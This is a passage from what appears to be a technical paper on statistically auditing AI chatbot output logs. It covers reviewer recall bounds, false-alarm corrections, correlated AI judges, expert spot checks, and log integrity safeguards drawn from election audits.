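The auditor can split the risk limit into α = α_1 + α_2. Any valid confidence sequence, such as that of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, gives the upper limit U on the verdict rate when run at risk α_1. Testing the reviewers on known harmful outputs gives a lower limit L on recall, with a chance of at most α_2 that L is too high. The auditor certifies the log once U/L is at or below θ0.

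If both limits are correct, then

θ ≤ θ_v/r ≤ U/L.

The certificate can therefore be false only if at least one of the limits is wrong. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the risk of a false certificate is at most α_1 + α_2 = α, even if the two tests aren't independent. Because U holds at every moment of the audit, so does U/L.

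Suppose reviewers in the recall test receive 29 harmful outputs, mixed in with ordinary ones, and flag all 29. If recall were below 90%, the probability of this would be less than 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%. For the same confidence that recall is at least 99%, reviewers would have to flag 299 out of 299 harmful outputs.

However, a 95% limit on recall uses the whole 5% risk and leaves none for U. It is usually best to assign most of the risk to the verdict rate. The table uses 4.5% for U and 0.5% for L, and assumes a log of a million outputs and a tolerance of 0.1%.

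| Known harmful outputs flagged | Recall supported at 95% confidence | Recall supported at 99.5% confidence | Clean verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 83% | 3,710 |
| 95 of 100 | 90% | 86% | 3,580 |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 98% | 3,150 |

With an even split of 2.5% each, the first row would need about 4,180 clean verdicts. Reviewers known to be perfect would need 2,990, so allowing for imperfect recall adds less reading than one might expect.

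If the auditor may extend the recall test until it succeeds, L must also be anytime-valid. The betting test works here too, with misses in place of harmful outputs. Against the hypothesis that recall is 90% or less, the largest stake multiplies the wealth by 1/0.9 for each catch, so reaching $20 still takes 29 catches, though a smaller stake is again safer.

### Finding harmful outputs to test with

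The calculation treats the 29 outputs as a random sample of the harm in the log, drawn in proportion to weight if weights differ. At a harm rate of 0.05%, an expert would have to read about 58,000 random outputs to find 29 harmful ones, which is three times the average number of reviews an expert would need to certify the log directly. The provider can avoid repeating this work by reusing the 29 examples for later logs, but then it has to assume that users haven't found new ways to provoke harm and that the reviewers haven't changed.

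Using a classifier to find the examples takes less work, but it will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose 70% of harmful outputs contain obvious warning words, and reviewers catch all of these but only 40% of the others, so their recall is 82%. If the classifier relies on the same words, reviewers will flag all 299 of its examples, and the auditor will credit them with a recall of 98%. A log with a harm rate of 0.115% would then have a verdict rate of about 0.094%, low enough to pass at a tolerance of 0.1%.

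The provider can also write harmful outputs itself and plant them among the real ones. Airport security does something similar, projecting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and told them afterwards where it was. Another experiment used two kinds of target, and the more often the planted targets were of one kind, the more they helped people find real targets of that kind.

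Planting can therefore raise recall, but mostly for harm that resembles the planted examples. If the planted outputs are all insults, reviewers may become good at spotting insults, and the test will show a high recall that doesn't extend to subtly dangerous medical advice. The planting also has to continue at the same rate throughout the audit, since recall may fall once it stops. Planting one output per hundred real ones adds only 1% to the reviewers' workload and gives 37 test cases in an audit of 3,700. The auditor must leave the planted outputs out of the tally.

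A separate test set in which half the outputs are harmful is likely to give a worse estimate of the reviewers' miss rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. If the same happened to reviewers who miss 5% of the harm in a balanced test set, they would miss 20% of the harm in the log.

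Reading chatbot replies differs from searching an image, and few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined tested a prevalence below 1%, so we can only guess the size of the effect in a log. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Reviewers of a log rarely get this feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller.

### Subtracting the false alarms

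The U/r bound ignores false alarms, which makes it safe but can prevent a good log from passing. If the auditor knows the false-alarm rate, it is tempting to subtract it. Rearranging θ_v = rθ + a(1 − θ) gives

θ = (θ_v − a)/(r − a).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for disease screening. It is exact if θ_v, r and a are the true values for the log. If they are estimates, the correction becomes unstable when a is close to θ_v, because it then depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

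Suppose the true harm rate is 0.05%, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The verdict rate is 0.145%. Even if the auditor knows it exactly, the corrected harm rate depends heavily on what the auditor believes about a:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.106% |
| 0.08% | 0.072% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.050% |
| 0.12% | 0.028% |
| 0.15% | −0.006% |

An error in recall matters far less. If the auditor assumed 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.064%.

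Negative results are common enough that the usual practice is to replace them with zero. In an audit, a zero obtained this way would be no evidence of a clean log. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[Var(θ_v) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(a)] / (r − a)².

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so nearly all the uncertainty from calibration comes from a. In the example, 10,000 outputs that experts have confirmed as harmless would give a standard error for a of 0.032 percentage points, almost two thirds of the harm rate. Reducing it to 0.005 points would take about 400,000 confirmed harmless outputs, and if experts could label that many, the correction would be unnecessary.

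Overestimating a is the dangerous mistake, because the auditor then dismisses real harm as false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns of the same error in disease control, where health officials who think a test gives more false positives than it does may wrongly declare a region free of disease. A safe version of the correction therefore uses a lower limit A on the false-alarm rate:

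θ ≤ (U − A)/(L − A).

The auditor now has to divide the risk limit among three limits. With A = 0, the formula is the U/L bound again.

Many audits can handle false alarms more simply by having experts check every output that the reviewers flag, usually a small number, and counting only the flags the experts confirm. If the experts are right, the rate of confirmed flags is exactly rθ, and the auditor can divide its upper limit by L without subtracting anything for false alarms. Checking the flags does not find the harmful outputs that the reviewers missed.

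Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance. An AI judge labels a large sample of n outputs. People label a small one with m_1 failures and m_0 successes, from which the auditor estimates r and a. A model exactly at the tolerance would have a verdict rate of v_0 = a + (r − a)θ0. At a 5% risk, the model passes if its observed verdict rate is below

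v_0 − 1.645 × √[v_0(1 − v_0)/n + θ0² r(1 − r)/m_1 + (1 − θ0)² a(1 − a)/m_0].

The last two terms under the root make the test stricter when the human sample is small. The theorem by Feng and colleagues includes an extra error that disappears only as all the samples grow, although they describe the error control as holding in finite samples. This is a weakness when harm is rare. If the human sample contains no false alarms, the estimate of a and its estimated variance are both zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about a. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may fail for rare events and suggest exact binomial limits, like those used for recall in the table above. The test is also designed for a single look at a sample of fixed size.

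They also derive a condition for when using a judge is better than testing on the human labels alone. For a harm rate of 0.05%, a tolerance of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.022%, or one mistake in 4,400 harmless outputs. The condition is much easier to meet in their own example, which uses a tolerance of 25%.

Even perfect knowledge of a reviewer's error probabilities leaves some uncertainty in a finite log. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, consider a fixed population with a fixed number of sick people and a test whose error probabilities are known. The usual formula for sampling without replacement says that the variance of the positive rate falls to zero once everyone has had the test. Ge and colleagues show that a further term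 remains:

[θr(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a(1 − a)]/N.

It is there because the number of errors in this round of testing is random. In the example, with 500 harmful outputs in a million, an auditor who had a verdict on every output and knew both probabilities exactly would still have a standard error of about 36 harmful outputs.

### Error rates from other outputs

The correction also goes wrong if r and a come from outputs unlike those in the log. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) examines this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An AI judge reads the record of each attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded. Developers often measure the judge's error rates once and then apply them to every agent.

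The paper cites an earlier analysis of three judges on a public benchmark of web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause, since long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways. Even so, an agent that tends to succeed by long routes would look much worse than it is.

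If r_0 and a_0 are the rates from the calibration data, and r and a are the true rates for the outputs under review, the corrected rate is wrong by

[θ(r − r_0) + (1 − θ)(a − a_0)] / (r_0 − a_0).

When harm in the log is rare, the second part dominates. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1% in the calibration data but 0.05% in the log, perhaps because the log contains fewer borderline topics. If recall is 90% in both, a log with a true harm rate of 0.12% will have a corrected rate of about 0.064%, which is 0.056 percentage points too low.

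Ameur and colleagues built a partly simulated test with four agents. Even with the exact error rates for the calibration data, the corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs ranked the four agents correctly.

One response is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of output, but this takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided the records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 calibration labels covered groups containing only 21% of the attempts. With 4,800 labels, coverage reached 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

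When some groups lack enough calibration data, the data give only a range for the overall rate. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow the answer only to a set of values. In an example from the paper, the groups with usable calibration contribute 0.445 to an agent's success rate. The remaining 20% of attempts could all be failures or all be successes, so the rate is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525, but applying the error rates from short records to the long ones gave 0.431, which is outside the range.

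A range like this is usually too wide for a certificate. If 0.2% of a log is in a language for which the auditor has no calibration data, the upper limit on the harm rate rises by up to 0.2 percentage points, twice the tolerance in the running example.

### Random checks by experts

The most reliable remedy is to have experts recheck a random sample of the first-stage verdicts, including verdicts of "harmless". When every output in the log has a verdict, for instance from an AI judge, the auditor can use the residual correction from the classifier section, with verdicts in place of scores. If an expert checks output i with probability q(i), the observation

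Z = θ_v + (h_i − v_i) × w_i/q(i)

equals θ on average. The auditor doesn't need to know r or a, and it doesn't matter whether they vary with topic or length, because the experts measure the total error in this log directly.

In the four-agent test by Ameur and colleagues, random expert checks kept the largest bias below 0.003, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. In the test with 48 groups, checking a random 12% of attempts gave an average error of about 2 points, no matter how few calibration labels there were.

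Sometimes the first stage covers only a random sample of the log, because people do it. The auditor can then have experts check each verdict with a known probability φ, and record

v + (h − v)/φ

if an expert checks the output, and v otherwise. This again equals h on average. The probability can depend on the verdict. Suppose experts check every flagged output and a random 10% of the rest. A confirmed flag then counts as 1, a false alarm as 0, and a miss that an expert discovers as 10, since it stands for about nine others that nobody rechecked.

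In one example, first-stage reviewers have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a large log has a harm rate of 0.05% against a tolerance of 0.1%. With the best constant stake, this audit takes about 83,000 first-stage reviews and 8,700 expert reviews on average, while experts working alone would need 19,500 reviews. If a first-stage review costs 20 cents and an expert paid $100 an hour takes ten minutes per review, the audit costs about $162,000, compared with about $325,000 for experts alone.

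This saving disappears when the log is clean. An observation of 10 must not bankrupt the bettor, so the largest stake is about a tenth of its usual size, and certification takes about 30,000 first-stage reviews. Experts would check about 3,000 of the unflagged outputs and 150 false alarms, slightly more than the 2,990 reviews they would need without the first stage. The earlier lower bound also applies to the experts' reviews, so a cleverer design can't help unless the auditor assumes something about what the first stage misses.

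Estimating the AI judge's recall first would take many more expert reviews than bounding the harm rate directly. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies detectors that select relevant items from a fixed collection. It bounds the number of relevant items a detector missed by sampling from the ones it excluded, and combines this with a second sample to get a lower limit on recall. Suppose an AI judge flags 5,000 of a million outputs and experts confirm that 450 of them are harmful. To show that the judge's recall is at least 90%, the experts must rule out more than 50 misses among the other 995,000 outputs, which takes about 57,000 reviews that find no harm. To show that the harm rate is below 0.1%, they only have to rule out 550 or more misses, which takes about 5,400 such reviews.

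### Several reviewers and no experts

When two reviewers make different mistakes, the overlap between their flags can be used to estimate each one's recall. Suppose both read the whole log, never raise false alarms, and each flag 900 outputs, including 810 that both flag. The second reviewer caught 810 of the 900 harmful outputs that the first caught, which suggests a recall of 90%. If the second reviewer's 900 flags cover 90% of the harmful outputs, the log contains 1,000 of them, including about ten that both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

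Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979 that also allows for false alarms. A common way to compute it starts with the majority vote as a provisional label for each output, estimates each reviewer's error rates from those labels, and then relabels the outputs, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates. The last two steps repeat until the labels and error rates stop changing.

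With at least three reviewers, the harm rate can be worked out without any correct labels. Let c_12 be the covariance between the verdicts of reviewers 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they flag the same output than chance would predict, and let T be the corresponding quantity for all three together. If the reviewers are better than chance and their mistakes are independent, Ameur and colleagues show that

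T² / (c_12 × c_13 × c_23) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)].

The reviewers' error rates cancel out, so the auditor can solve for θ. The equation has two solutions, θ and 1 − θ, and the sign of T shows which is right. Two reviewers aren't enough if they can raise false alarms, because their verdicts provide only three numbers and there are five unknowns.

All of this depends on conditional independence. Among harmful outputs, whether one reviewer misses an output must be unrelated to whether another does, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless outputs. If the log in the two-reviewer example also contained 200 harmful outputs in a new kind of slang that neither reviewer understood, each reviewer would still flag 900 outputs, 810 of them the same. The method would still give an estimate of 1,000 harmful outputs and a recall of 90%, when the correct figures are 1,200 and 75%. Adding a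 third reviewer who didn't understand the slang either would not correct the error.

AI judges share many blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39, and a standard formula for the number of independent votes,

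k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

gives about 2.2 for k = 9. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of their accuracy would have been right in nearly every such case.

The majority vote was 72% accurate, compared with about 94% for simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes. The Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of gaps like this one. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and most outputs in a log would be easier to judge. But the panel also had about two effective votes when choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a task on which it was far more accurate.

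*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) considers what a panel of models can establish when their errors may depend on each other in any way. The paper does not assume independence because the models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. Without that assumption, no number of verdicts determines the harm rate, and any useful bound requires external calibration, such as a validated lower limit on a judge's recall.

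Ameur and colleagues allow for limited dependence among the three judges. In one of their examples, the true rate was 0.525, and the method that assumes independence gave 0.502. Allowing for the dependence actually present in the simulation gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597. The amount of dependence to allow for can't be determined from the judges' verdicts, so it also has to come from human labels or a limit fixed in advance. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human checks as the default and the panel as a secondary analysis. As they increased the dependence, the panel method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while that of a random 10% human audit stayed below 1 point.

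### Finite logs, free stopping and imperfect experts

A log audit needs a method that works on a finite list, lets the auditor stop at any time, and allows for mistakes by the final reviewer. None of the published methods in the following table does all three.

| Method | Finite list | Any stopping time | Mistakes it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron and Baldock, 1998 | Yes | No | The test's, at known rates |
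| Ge and colleagues | Yes | No | The test's, at known rates |
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | The AI judge's |
| Gao and colleagues | No | Yes | The AI judges' |
| Ameur and colleagues | No | Yes | The AI judge's |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Those in the original labels |

The oldest of these comes from veterinary medicine. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes Cameron and Baldock's method for using an imperfect test to show that the share of sick animals in a finite herd is below a stated level. The method combines the hypergeometric distribution with the test's error rates, and gives the largest number of positive results that still supports the claim. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* applies it to African swine fever on an island with 5,000 pigs. The test catches 98% of infections and has a false-alarm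 rate of 0.1%, so 29 negative results are enough to rule out an infection rate of 10% at a 5% risk of error. This is effectively a certificate, but the sample size is fixed in advance and the error rates are assumed.

The newer methods allow repeated looks at the data. Ameur and colleagues monitored 200 simulated streams of 3,000 attempts each. Ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated each time, contained the true rate after every attempt in only 53.5% of streams, while their confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. Their theorem requires the expected result of the next attempt to stay the same, which rules out sampling without replacement from a small benchmark. Gao and colleagues likewise assume independent cases from a fixed source.

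The test for a finite log updates μ_t after each draw by subtracting the harm found so far. When experts check only some of the verdicts, the auditor doesn't know how much to subtract for the unchecked outputs. Drawing with replacement, as described earlier, avoids this problem. If every output already has a first-stage verdict, the auditor can instead draw without replacement using the ATLAS method of Lin and colleagues, because experts check every record it draws.

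These three recent methods all treat the expert or human labels as correct. To allow for experts who miss harm, the auditor can divide the risk limit again. If the experts' labels give an upper limit U and their recall is at least L, the harm rate is at most U/L. This follows from the union bound, as with ordinary reviewers, and holds for a finite log at any stopping time. If the experts flagged 29 of 29 known harmful outputs, they would need 3,710 clean reviews, the same number as in the first table.

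But the auditor can't use the experts' own labels to choose outputs for testing their recall, because those labels leave out any harm that all the experts miss. The auditor needs outputs that other evidence shows to be harmful, such as a reply in which the auditor changed a dosage to a toxic one, or a reply that later turned out to have injured someone. For other kinds of harm, such as a reply that subtly encourages a delusion, there may be no better standard than the experts' judgment, and the certificate can then cover only the harm that experts would recognise.

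## Whether the log and the random draw can be trusted

The calculations so far assume that the log contains every output it should, unaltered, and that the auditor draws from it at random. Election auditors check assumptions like these in a compliance audit before they do any statistics, because a risk-limiting audit requires a trustworthy record of the votes (Stark, *ALPHA*). Under the strict standard in *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011), an election fails this audit unless there is strong evidence that officials protected the ballots properly, even if nobody has found signs of tampering. *SOBA* would then have officials declare no winner and hold the election again.

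### Three counts in Georgia

In the official results of the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden led in Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes. The state counted the ballots by machine, then by hand, then by machine again. Its secretary of state called the hand count a "100 percent risk-limiting audit" and said it proved the machines accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, finds no evidence of widespread fraud but concludes that none of the three counts can establish who won.

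Most of the evidence comes from Fulton County, which includes Atlanta. The two machine counts there contain 528,776 and 527,925 ballot records, although they should cover the same ballots. During the recount, workers scanned at least 214 machine-printed ballots twice within about five minutes. Stark could tell because the same votes appear in the same order in both scans, including odd write-ins such as Willie Nelson. The published totals for the hand count omit at least 11 tally sheets, with more than 3,900 votes. In one precinct, the three counts gave Donald Trump 193, 243 and 162 election-day votes.

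Officials had no independent inventory of the ballots, so nobody could tell which count was right. Stark's remedy requires officials to list every container and the number of ballots it holds, without using the voting system, so that the audit doesn't rely on the system it is checking.

The second problem is that even with a perfect inventory, an accurate hand count could have counted wrong votes. Most voters used machines that print their choices on paper, and few people check the printout, so a machine could have printed the wrong name without the voter noticing.

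### How a log goes wrong

An AI provider writes the log, stores it and reports its length, so the provider's count can't show whether records are missing. Many gaps have innocent causes, such as a logging server crash, a user deleting a conversation, a retention rule that erases old records, or a business customer's contract that forbids storage. A record can also be wrong. If the app displayed something different from the model output in the log, reviewing the log won't reveal the difference.

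Extra records also distort the harm rate. Suppose a log of a million outputs contains 1,500 harmful ones, and the provider's test scripts add another million harmless greetings. The harm rate falls from 0.15% to 0.075%, below the tolerance of 0.1%. If the extra records were instead copies, so that every output appeared twice, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one matching pair about 90% of the time. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* uses a similar test to detect repeated serial numbers on ballots. Checking for matches would not detect invented greetings that all differ, so the auditor also has to trace sampled outputs back to requests from real customers.

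The best check on completeness is a second count that doesn't depend on the log, for example from billing records or network traffic. The two counts must agree very closely. Fulton County's published hand count differed from its first machine count by about 0.12%, and an unexplained gap of that size in a log would exceed the whole tolerance.

### Counting missing outputs as harmful

The SOBA audit counts a missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up. In a log audit, the auditor should likewise give a harm label of 1 to any output that the provider can't supply. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, the provider could hide harmful outputs by claiming to have lost them. In a log with a harm rate of 0.15%, withholding two thirds of the harmful outputs drawn would make the rate look like 0.05%.

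When the provider knows which outputs are missing, it should list them and their weights before the audit. The auditor can then count them all as harmful at the start, with a stake of zero, and bet only on the rest. The table shows the effect on a log of a million equally weighted outputs, with a tolerance of 0.1% and a risk limit of 5%.

| Missing outputs | Harmful outputs among the rest that would make the log fail | Clean reviews needed |
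|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,990 |
| 200 | 800 | 3,740 |
| 500 | 500 | 5,970 |
| 900 | 100 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 or more | None needed | No certificate possible |

If 0.2% of the outputs are missing, all of them could be harmful, which would put the harm rate at twice the tolerance or more. The log then can't qualify even if an expert reads the other 998,000 outputs and finds no harm. The provider has to recover the records, accept a tolerance above 0.2%, or limit its claim to the outputs it kept. Limiting the claim can be reasonable, for instance if a fifth of all traffic comes from customers whose contracts forbid storage. But the provider must decide this before the draw, and the exclusion must be stated in the certificate.

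People may be especially likely to delete conversations that upset or embarrassed them, so it is risky to assume that the missing outputs are about as harmful as the others. Many certificates that would otherwise fail would hold under that assumption.

Ordinary deletion can use up the tolerance quickly. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month. A chatbot log that shrank at the same rate would lose 0.1% of its outputs in about a day and a half.

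### Commit first, then draw

The provider should finalize the policy, the weights and the log before anyone knows which outputs the auditor will read. To prove that it hasn't changed the log afterwards, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, using a hash function to turn each record into a short code. Anyone who has the record can recompute the code, but finding a different record with the same code is practically impossible. When the auditor draws an output, the provider hands over the record and the auditor checks it against the published code.

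Hashing the text alone would leak information. A reply such as "Done!" would always produce the same code, so an outsider could hash common replies and look for the resulting codes in the list. Benaloh and colleagues use commitments to hide which ballot each published vote came from. To prevent guessing, they add a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing, and recommend that it be at least 128 bits long. The provider reveals the salt only for the records the auditor draws.

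The next step is to choose a seed, the number a published program uses to generate the reading order. Benaloh and colleagues suggest that officials and observers each contribute to the seed, or that someone rolls ten-sided dice in public. They also insist that the seed be chosen only once. A provider that picked the seed alone could try many in secret. In a log with 1,500 harmful outputs, about one seed in 90 gives 2,990 harmless outputs in a row. If the provider has already used a classifier to find roughly where the harmful outputs are, a computer could find such a seed in seconds. When several parties contribute numbers, each should commit to its own before anyone reveals theirs, because otherwise the last party to reveal its number can choose the result.

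| Step | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the policy, weights, tolerance and betting rule | Definitions chosen to suit the results | A lax policy |
| Close the log and compare it with an independent count | Large unexplained gaps | Outputs missing from both counts |
| Publish the commitment | Later edits, deletions and additions | Omissions and false records from before the commitment |
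| Generate the seed with outsiders | A reading order that avoids harm | A secret earlier audit of the same log |
| Draw, and count unavailable records as harmful | Convenient losses | Reviewers' mistakes |

The provider must commit to the log before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it could arrange the log so that harmless outputs filled the positions due for review.

The commitment binds the provider to whatever it published, including any gaps. Users could help find gaps if they could download their own conversations, with the salts, and look for the matching codes. If the provider had left out 1,000 of a million outputs, checking 3,000 outputs at random would expose at least one omission about 95% of the time. But the users who check won't be a random sample, and a dishonest provider could omit the outputs of people who seem unlikely to check.

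### Rough inventories and uneven draws

The paper on statistical ballot manifests estimates that making an exact inventory, by counting the ballots in every batch, takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. A rough count isn't enough by itself, because errors in the count about as large as the winner's margin can void the audit's guarantee.

The proposed shortcut uses the precise batch sizes that the voting machines declare, even though officials don't trust them. Officials first make their own rough estimate of each batch's size, perhaps by weighing it, to rule out gross errors in the declared sizes. They then draw some batches, with probability proportional to declared size, and count those by hand. If the sampled batches all match closely, only a small share of the ballots is likely to be in badly miscounted batches. The auditor counts the remaining uncertainty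 toward the risk limit. For a comparison audit in California at a 3% margin, the paper estimates that this would reduce the total time by a factor of about 438.

A provider could check a very large log in a similar way. Suppose the log has 100,000 batches, and billing totals establish that no batch is missing more than 10% of its declared size. The auditor draws 2,650 batches and reconstructs their exact sizes from network records. If they all match the declared sizes, the auditor can be 99.5% confident that inaccurate batches hold less than 0.2% of the logged outputs, and therefore that fewer than 0.02% are missing. Counting the missing outputs as harmful and lowering the risk limit by 0.5 percentage points raises the number of reviews in a clean audit from about 3,000 to about 3,900. But the check requires network records that the logging system didn't produce.

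The draw may also be slightly uneven. In Sridhar and Rivest's trials of cutting stacks of ballots, a single cut left some ballots 2.5 times as likely to end up on top as they should be. Repeating the cut six times would reduce the largest excess to about 0.2%. Sridhar and Rivest require officials to fix the number of cuts in advance, so that nobody can stop when a ballot they like is on top.

Faulty software might favour some parts of the log when drawing outputs for review. When harm is rare, the danger is that it draws harmful outputs too rarely. If every unread output has at least 90% of its fair chance at each draw, the auditor can compensate by reducing μ_t by 10%, where μ_t is the average harm rate assumed for the unread outputs in the bet. A clean audit of a million outputs then takes about 3,320 reviews instead of 2,990. If the software can never select some outputs, those outputs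 are effectively missing and should count as harmful.

### Who could run the audit

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of the largest online services. Companies must give their auditors access to "all relevant data and premises", and auditors must justify the size and method of their samples. This access is close to what a log audit needs.

In practice, auditors have used small samples. Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 early risk assessments and audit reports. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 cases when more than 250 were available, and at least 15 more if it found exceptions. An audit of the retailer Zalando tested 16 notices. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for setting sample sizes without saying which ones, and KPMG gave less detail than EY.

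A sample of 25 may be enough to show that a procedure, such as answering complaints, usually works, but it provides very little evidence about rare harm. If all 25 cases are clean, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence.

These rules will soon apply to part of ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026) classifies it as a very large online search engine and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that independent audits will cover the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.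 Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study systemic risks, while other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would exclude private conversations.

*Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reports that American lawmakers have proposed audits too. A bill in the California Legislature would require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent audits of their child-safety duties. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* describes a bill, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, for outside audits of large developers' safety practices. An auditor can check a company's practices without seeing a random sample of its conversations, so laws like these wouldn't necessarily make a log audit possible.

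### Private conversations

A log audit exposes fewer private records than an election audit might. When a reported election result is wrong, officials may have to examine every ballot to correct it. If a log audit is going badly, the auditor can stop and leave the log uncertified. Up to that point, the auditor needs only the published codes, the weights and a few thousand records.

Removing names and addresses before review would protect users further, but it can hide harm from the reviewers. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's home address, a redacted copy of its reply may look harmless. Someone independent of the provider therefore has to compare the original with the published code and check what the redaction took out.

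Deletion rights are harder to reconcile with an audit. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would bar chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than five years, with exceptions for legal duties. That would leave plenty of time for an audit. But EPIC, an American privacy group, describes a chatbot bill that would also let users delete their retained logs, which could create gaps in the log within days.

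A provider could reduce this problem by committing to each day's outputs that night. The next morning, a public seed would give every output a random number between 0 and 1. At the end of the month, the auditor would read the outputs in order of their numbers, which is a random order for the whole month. This assumes that the provider doesn't change how it runs later days in response to earlier draws. The provider would have to keep only the outputs with numbers below 0.01, about 10,000 in a million, until the review. With a constant stake of 0.8, that is enough to certify the log even if reviewers find three harmful outputs. The provider would still need a legal basis for keeping those records after a user asked it to delete them. Without one, each deleted record that came up for review would count as harmful.
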